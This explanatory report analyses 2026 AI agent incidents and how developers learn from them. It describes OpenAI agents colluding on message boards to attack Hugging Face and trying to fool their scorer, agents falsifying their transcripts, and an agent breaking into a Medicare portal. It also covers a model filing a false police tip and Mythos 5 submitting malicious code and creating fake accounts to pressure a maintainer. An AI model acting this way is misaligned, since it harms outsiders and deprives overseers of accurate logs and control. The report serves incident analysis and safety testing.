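Each of these events was an incident because agents had broken limits that OpenAI set for them, although none had yet caused newsworthy harm. The June alert came two weeks before the attack and involved the same test, kind of server and behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that AI developers can learn something urgent from events without a victim.

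OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It explains that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and that such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing safety or security categories. Staff apparently treated the July outage as an ordinary security problem. They repaired the server, but the agents' behaviour was the more important fault.

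OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company has also extended its automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI built the current monitors after it knew what to look for.

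### What the logs revealed about causes

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. In response, a developer can, for example, remove broken tasks or limit how long an agent keeps trying.

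The logs also contained evidence that training was a cause. In rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this because it helped them succeed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage. During that run, the rate of more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, so counting only the total would have missed the increase.

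### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two of the three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

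METR's visit was originally meant to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample favoured agents that had joined in, so it was poorly suited to working out why some agents did so. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so there were about 1,300 distinct transcripts in total.

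The extra time helped the team correct a misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project rather than the name of an agent.

By the end, METR had the full chains of thought in those transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR estimates that its transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the board during the main period.

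But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from replaying the incident under changed conditions. The UK AI Security Institute later did this with an incident of its own.

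OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The questions did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, how the behaviour had developed during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own servers, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not check the report's claims about training.

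OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what METR published. The company limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, citing intellectual property, although METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions METR marked.

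### What METR found

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Their chains of thought indicate that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined mostly because they thought it would help the group.

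OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR's concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation seems better to me, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so much of the agents' behavior resulted from a false belief about the scorer. No outside observer could have learned this from the damage to Hugging Face's servers.

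Because of that belief, the agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These findings conflict unless the monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received.

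An AI agent with enough access may be able to change the logs that incident investigators rely on, unlike a crashed car, which cannot rewrite its own sensor data. Developers therefore need to keep a copy of the logs where the agent cannot reach it.

A related weakness in METR's analysis is that it relied on AI agents for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The reading agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an attempt to slip a change into Hugging Face's private code but did not make clear that it was malicious. METR checked what it could by hand and expects that errors remain.

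Hugging Face's records provide a partial check on OpenAI's. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's timeline of 17,613 actions, which places the agents' first root-level command on an outside machine at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's timeline places the first confirmed root access at 11:34 that day. If both entries concern the same machine, Hugging Face's records filled a gap of more than seven hours in OpenAI's.

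### The questions still open

Human decisions are the least documented part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report has almost no verbatim reasoning from either the models or the employees. The lack of employees' reasoning matters more, since METR supplied some of the models' reasoning. Someone decided on June 27 to let the test continue, and another laboratory would want to know what information that person had and what would have been lost by stopping the test. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

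American politicians have also asked for more disclosure. Representative Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its reply to an earlier letter was insufficient because the company had not released the logs. A week later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. METR, however, found the company very forthcoming with data and answers. These views are compatible because OpenAI shared information freely within a scope that excluded its own conduct.

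### Other incidents, and how long they took to surface

The table compares the Hugging Face attack with other incidents from 2026. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

| Incident | Event | Company detected it | Affected party notified | Made public | Found by | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 |
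| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI | 83 |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | – | Early September | OpenAI staff knew; Reuters reported it | – |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | – | – | – | July 30 to September 9 | – | – |
| Google: Gemini | – | – | – | September | – | – |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | July 18 | After September 18 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic | 81 |

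The Medicare case has the best-documented delays because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Public databases seldom contain near misses like the failed attempt. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

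OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) puts the cost of such reviews at $500,000 a day for 50 petabytes of data. The size of the search could explain why OpenAI took so long to find the breach, but not why it then waited four weeks to report it.

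Disclosure took longer in Australia. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for 35 hours. The agency did not confirm the flaw until September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported the prime minister's announcement, which came two weeks after the email and 97 days after the breach.

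Reports differ even on the date of this incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives June 18, because it was still the previous day in much of the world when the agent accessed the portal. Such differences can make one incident look like two.

Anthropic was about as slow to notify the police in Philadelphia. One of its models filled in an online form about an unsolved murder with false information, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover this. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip, and so at most 19 days after the discovery. Most of the delay therefore came before the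 discovery, unlike the last month of delay in the Medicare case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to publish an account of the incident.

Anthropic investigated four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) attributes them partly to a misconfiguration. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but their test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real. A Gemini model from Google and a model from Meta also entered real companies' systems during tests.

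### Who notices an agent's mistake

In the study of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, which suggests that a developer relying on monitors alone would miss many incidents, or at least learn of them later. But customers can easily tell when a cloud service stops working, while a detective who reads a false tip has no particular reason to suspect an AI model. Nothing in the released Australian timeline suggests that anyone there noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email arrived.

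The developer's logs may be the only way to discover quiet failures like these. Searching the logs months later helps investigators learn the causes but is too slow for an early warning. The owner of the Medicare portal went 83 days with a security hole that OpenAI's agent had already found, and a criminal could have found it too.

Employees are another source of information about incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the site. In this case, the company detected the incident but failed to share the information outside.

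### What an agent incident record should hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that too little information is public to work out why an agent failed. They divide possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

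The Hugging Face attack involved three factors: training had rewarded improvised communication, the agents faced impossible tasks and messages from other agents, and they were wrong about the scorer. A repair based on a record of only one of these factors would have been incomplete.

To tell such causes apart, the paper recommends activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It separates what a report should include from what a company should keep and show to investigators on request. This helps with sensitive material such as a user's private messages, which an investigator may need but nobody should publish. The table applies these categories to the Hugging Face attack and adds one row for human decisions and one for exposure.

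| Part of the record | Published | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Timeline of key events, summary of the instructions, about thirty quotations from chains of thought | The full transcripts, which METR saw |
| System documentation and access | GPT-5.6 Sol's name, a general description of the research model | Details of the research model's training, and any chance to run it |
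| Tools and surroundings | The software the agents misused, the safeguards that were switched off | The name of one outside service |
| Human decisions | Dates of alerts and what staff did | Why staff let the test continue in June |
| Exposure | "Tens of thousands" of agents launched | The exact number, and how long they ran |

By this standard, the Hugging Face record is unusually good, and far better than anything in the public databases. The early accounts of the Philadelphia tip are very poor. As Mitchell pointed out in October, they did not identify the model or explain how it had sent the tip. Another developer could learn from them to block its agents from police websites, but they do not explain why a model would invent evidence about a murder.

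### How far these cases can be trusted

Even the Hugging Face record can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the 3/p bound assumes that each task is an independent trial, and these agents recruited each other. An analyst could count 700 failures or one, and the agents' behaviour on the board suggests that one is more accurate. A laboratory that tests agents separately could therefore see no failures in thousands of runs and still be unprepared for what the agents do when they interact.

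The published cases are few and probably unrepresentative. According to Cross, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, while only a handful of cases are public in any detail. The German wiki shows that a company can leave out a serious incident. Incidents involving a famous victim or a government are more likely to become public, regardless of what they reveal about the models.

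Companies have some good reasons to hold details back. Publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers, and naming an affected organisation can harm it. OpenAI limited quotations mainly to protect its intellectual property, a reason that serves the company itself and is harder for outsiders to judge. Investigators who depend on companies' invitations also have a reason to be polite. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

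In July, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI has since adopted part of this approach. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on September 16 with six reports from the previous six months, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting problems internally. The framework is voluntary, but that does not determine whether the law required OpenAI or Anthropic to report any of these events.

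Outside investigators could correct for some of this selection by drawing a random sample from all of a laboratory's agent runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. They could then compare the failures with successful runs to find what only the failures had in common, and the sample would provide the missing measure of exposure. METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion, so they contain little about the tens of thousands of other agents, many of which may have faced the same impossible tasks and given up.

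## Turning incident records into training data and tests

Suppose the developer of the car that cannot recognise people under umbrellas has the car's full recording of the collision. Its engineers can replay the recording to check whether a new version of the software brakes in time. They can alter it, adding heavier rain or a patterned umbrella, to find out how far the fault extends. They can also train the software on it to remove the fault. The results of training are the hardest to judge, because a fix that works on the recorded collision may not work on any other.

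### What a replay needs besides the recording

A recorded incident is an accurate test of new software only until that software acts differently from the original. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a real driver behind it would brake too, but the van in the replay keeps its recorded speed and passes through the car. An AI agent's log has the same gap, because it contains responses only to the commands the agent actually ran. Engineers therefore need a simulator to supply the missing reactions, and the test result depends partly on that simulator.

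The result also depends on which part of the software the replay tests. Some simulations give the planning software a ready-made list of nearby objects and their positions. The pedestrian is on the list, so the car brakes and passes the test, even though the camera software would still miss her. Only a replay that includes the camera images can reproduce the umbrella fault.

### Waymo and the fatal crashes of Chandler, Arizona

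Cars with human drivers seldom record crashes in such detail, so engineers who want to learn from those crashes usually start from police files. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), all Waymo employees, did this for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs robotaxis. They identified the city's fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and reconstructed each vehicle's speed and direction. They then reran each crash in simulation, replacing the human drivers with Waymo's software one at a time. Waymo (2021) said it had left out crashes in situations its cars would not face, such as those outside its operating area.

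That left 72 crashes and 91 simulations. In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It prevented 82% of these collisions and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% ended much as before, and in all of them another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind.

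The perfect score doesn't demonstrate much skill. Every driver in that group had made a move that led to a death, so software that drives normally would avoid most of these crashes. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample, 52 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Waymo later used the same reconstructions for a harder comparison, against a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road.

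The team also simulated each crash only once, although speeds estimated from police files are uncertain and a slightly faster car might have changed the outcome. The study tested the software's behavior but did not model sensor faults, so it would not have revealed an umbrella fault. Most importantly, these were crashes by human drivers, and automated cars may fail in ways that no human driver does.

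### From crash report to simulated crash, step by step

More than 2,500 detailed reports sit in one NHTSA crash-injury database alone, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), but experts need a lot of time to turn each one into a test. Several teams now use language models to do part of this work. Salsabil and Elbaum (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that works as follows:

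1. A program reads a federal crash report, which has 1,000 to 1,500 fields. It extracts the coordinates, the type of crash, and each vehicle's speed, direction and point of impact. It discards reports that lack the coordinates, the road layout or the vehicles' movements before the crash.
2. The program downloads the surrounding roads from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and converts them for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA normally stops vehicles from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic, so the program merges lanes to make such crashes possible.
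3. A language model estimates where each vehicle started by working backwards from the collision. If it places a vehicle off the road or facing the wrong way, the program reports the error and asks again.
4. The program drives both vehicles along the estimated paths and compares the result with the report. The collision must happen within 5 metres of the reported place and within two clock positions of the reported points of impact (12 o'clock is the front of the car). Each vehicle must also turn or go straight as reported.

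Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 52 passed. The system failed on 17 because it cannot yet handle overpasses and tunnels, on 10 because the report was incomplete, and on 8 because the reported location was inconsistent. In the remaining 13, the simulated vehicles never collided.

A reconstruction can pass and still be inaccurate. Two clock positions are 60 degrees, so a reported blow to the front of a car can become a blow to its front corner. Different paths can also lead to the same collision, and the language model's path is a guess. A developer can use these scenarios to test whether its software would avoid a crash like the reported one, but should be careful about inferring what caused the original.

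For now the system handles only crashes between two vehicles, so it could not reconstruct the umbrella collision. It would also struggle with many of the crashes that matter most here, because an entry in the federal file on automated vehicles gives it little to work from when the company has withheld the narrative and the road name is missing. Salsabil and Elbaum released their code and all 52 scenarios. They point out that nobody can check *CrashAgent* (2025), a similar system, because neither its code nor its data is public.

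### Variations, and how to weight them

Once a crash has been written as a computer program, engineers can easily generate variations of it. In Scenic, a programming language for such scenes, they can enter a range instead of a single number. For example, a pedestrian might step out anywhere from 10 to 30 metres ahead, with a different distance in each run. One tool translates police reports directly into Scenic, although language models sometimes write scenarios that contradict themselves or do not run.

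The failure rate across such variations depends on which ones the engineer chooses, so it can't be read as the failure rate on the road. If the engineer chooses mostly short distances, the car will hit the pedestrian more often in the tests than it would in real traffic.

Shuo Feng and colleagues solved a version of this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around the car being tested to make dangerous moves when a crash was possible. Almost all driving is uneventful and would have obscured the useful examples, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then weighted each simulated crash by how likely such moves are in real traffic to estimate the real crash rate. This sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.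 The rare moments improved the test, but the car itself did not learn from them.

### Does training on rare events improve driving?

Another team at Waymo did train the driving software. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Eli Bronstein and colleagues (2022) scored recorded driving situations by difficulty and trained a planner mainly on the hard ones. With only a tenth of the data, it had 15% fewer collisions in simulation than a planner trained on all of it. A planner trained on an ordinary tenth did about as well as the one trained on everything.

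This controlled comparison suggests that more data from ordinary driving adds little once a developer has plenty of it. But the hard situations came from Waymo's own driving logs, where most presumably ended safely. The experiment therefore supports recording difficult moments, including near misses, but does not show that a few dozen crash reports from other companies would have the same effect.

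### The UK AI Security Institute replays its own incident

The most informative replay of an AI agent's failure so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated "persona".

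*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. When an agent's history becomes too long to process, the model writes a summary of it and carries on from there. The AISI team produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's commands.

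To vary how much the summary revealed, the team added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In separate runs, the team stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four of these statements in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue its task with all 16 statements in the summary, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

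A developer who read only the original log might have concluded that agents need clearer information about who is real, but the replay suggests that such information would not have stopped Mythos 5.

The model also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers also keep such files. Sometimes it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded it because it helped the model complete tasks. They could not check this because they had no details of the training.

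The replay was not exact, because the team replaced words in the original summary that might have encouraged the attack, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. The other models in the experiment also had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had produced. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they acknowledged, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

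### One hundred variations of the same incident

A single incident cannot show whether a model has a general tendency, so the team also had software write 100 new scenarios. In each, a model has failed several times at a hacking exercise and could attack an outsider to get further. The table gives the results for eight models.

| Model | Runs | Delivered malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back | Stated that its tools' results were fake |
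|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
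| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The reasons behind a model's attack rate matter as much as the rate itself. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easy. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher with more room.

Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is because Anthropic's newer models behave better or because they are better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer models suspected this much more often, and models that suspect it generally do not attack.

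For OpenAI's models, the bias may be in the opposite direction. The attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and so did the share of runs in which the model's output described its tools' results as fake. A model that treats everything in a test as fake may attack more than it would in real use. AISI's figures could therefore understate the risk from Anthropic's newer models and overstate the risk from OpenAI's newest model.

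It would still be wrong to dismiss an attack just because the model believed it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 believed this in July, but the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed such a belief in 0.76% of its real internal traffic.

### What models do when they suspect a test

A model's behavior in a safety test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models tested by OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its score substantially,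 and telling it a wrong purpose lowered its score. For example, an agent that thinks a safety test measures persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

This fits the AISI results. A hacking exercise gives a model a strong reason to think its testers want it to break in, so the 60% figure for Mythos 5 may overstate how often it would attack strangers in ordinary work.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Replaying an incident can therefore make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises the replay as a test.

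A replay gives a model an additional clue that it is being tested, because someone else wrote part of its history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a test that inserts a transcript of misbehaviour into a model's history, as if the model had produced it, and checks whether the model continues the misbehaviour or admits to it. Logs of the Hugging Face attack would suit such a test well. To pass dishonestly every time, a misaligned model would have to distinguish inserted misbehaviour from its own, then always admit to the inserted misbehaviour and never to its own. Doing all of this is hard, but the model can do the first part just by noticing unfamiliar writing.

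### Replaying ordinary conversations

Developers can avoid many of the clues that tip a model off to a test by replaying real conversations that weren't chosen because something went wrong. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

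OpenAI also has a test made of prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, which is in effect a collection of recorded failures. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Predictions from the ordinary conversations were right 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. The test probably did worse because a new model can stop making its predecessor's mistakes and start making others.

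The best available evidence indicates that testing a new model against a library of past incidents can reveal whether an old failure has come back, but little about how often the model will fail overall.

The forecasts from ordinary conversations were only about as accurate overall as assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of that error arose because the replay imitated ChatGPT's tools imperfectly. With perfect imitation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

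OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that it gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Outside groups can therefore use public chats to compare several companies' models on the same conversations, although public data can replace private chats more easily than it can replace agents' long tasks.

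### Training language models on recorded failures

To train an agent on a failure, developers can cut the transcript just before the mistake, let the agent continue from there many times, and reinforce the attempts in which it stops or asks for permission. Training the agent to imitate the full transcript would teach it the mistake. The record therefore has to show where the agent went wrong and what it should have done instead.

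OpenAI has tried a related approach. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, it paused the model's internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It reported that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging but not controlled evidence, because OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and took other steps to improve the model's alignment. A controlled experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the incident records and one without, and test both on incidents from a different product.

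A model needs to be tested on incidents other than those it was trained on because it may overfit, learning the particular examples instead of the general lesson. A camera system trained on one recording may learn to brake only for a black umbrella on that crossing. Scanlon and colleagues warned that judging Waymo's software by the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting its design to those crashes, so Waymo also tests it on a database of thousands of other conflicts. Overfitting may be a greater danger for language models, since their behaviour can depend on wording. When Angell and colleagues reworded a single question, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

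Training can also spread a failure to other behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that exploit flaws in how training scores them. The models became misaligned in other ways too. Standard safety training made them behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when they worked as agents. A developer who trains on recorded failures should test the model on agent tasks unrelated to those failures, because chat tests alone could miss the misalignment.

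### When a published incident becomes training data

Publishing an incident lets other developers test for it, but their models may later train on the published account. A model trained on an account of the AISI incident may recognise a replay of it and behave well for that reason alone. AISI has published the edited summary from its experiment, which helps other researchers check the work but makes the summary a less reliable test of future models. The 100 variations reduce this problem, as long as someone keeps a fresh set private.

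AISI shared the original transcripts more cautiously. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could see them in full, a larger group could see redacted versions, and AISI is giving METR access for an independent review. Restricting access this way keeps the most useful details off the internet, but it also means that most developers never see them.

A more unusual worry is that training on accounts of misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of invented documents about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove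 them.

This is good evidence that such text affects models, at least small ones, but weaker evidence against publishing incident reports. The models were trained on many documents written for the experiment, whereas real incident reports are a tiny share of internet text, and most treat the behaviour as a fault that needed repair. The best result also came from adding examples of good behaviour. A developer worried about incident reports could leave them out of its training text, which would be easier if publishers labelled them clearly, or add accounts of agents that met the same situation and stopped.

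### Real and invented failures

Real records are scarce and expensive, so developers will always be tempted to invent failures instead. The table compares the options.

| Source | Number available | Main cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording of an incident | Very few | Finding the incident and storing the logs | Real up to the point where the new system acts differently |
| Reconstruction from a written report | Thousands of reports, of which perhaps half are usable | Filling in missing details and checking the result | Real place and outcome, estimated path |
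| Variations of a real incident | Almost unlimited | Computing time and checking for nonsense | Real kind of failure, unknown frequency |
| Ordinary conversations | Around 1.3 million in the OpenAI study | Access to private data | Real openings, imitated tools |
| Wholly invented failures | Almost unlimited | Computing time and checking for nonsense | Limited to what someone, or some model, thought of |

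Invented failures are the better choice when developers already know what they are looking for and need thousands of examples, but they cannot replace the first real record of a failure that nobody expected. If a tester had asked a model before July to invent a hundred dangerous situations for an agent, perhaps none would have involved an agent that mistakes a real stranger for part of its exercise and attacks. After AISI recorded one such case, testers could use software to generate many similar ones.

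## What reporting rules require of AI developers

AISI chose to publish its incident, and OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much to disclose about most of theirs. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. But these laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses, and the best-known incidents of 2026 probably fell below their thresholds.

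### The state and European rules

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the values that training sets), or their alteration or theft, if this "results in death or bodily injury".
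- Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model, if it causes "death or bodily injury".
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific actions by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

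New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as almost identical. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, and both give developers less time to report incidents than California does. New York allows 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage set the same maximum.

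The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that details how to comply with Article 55.

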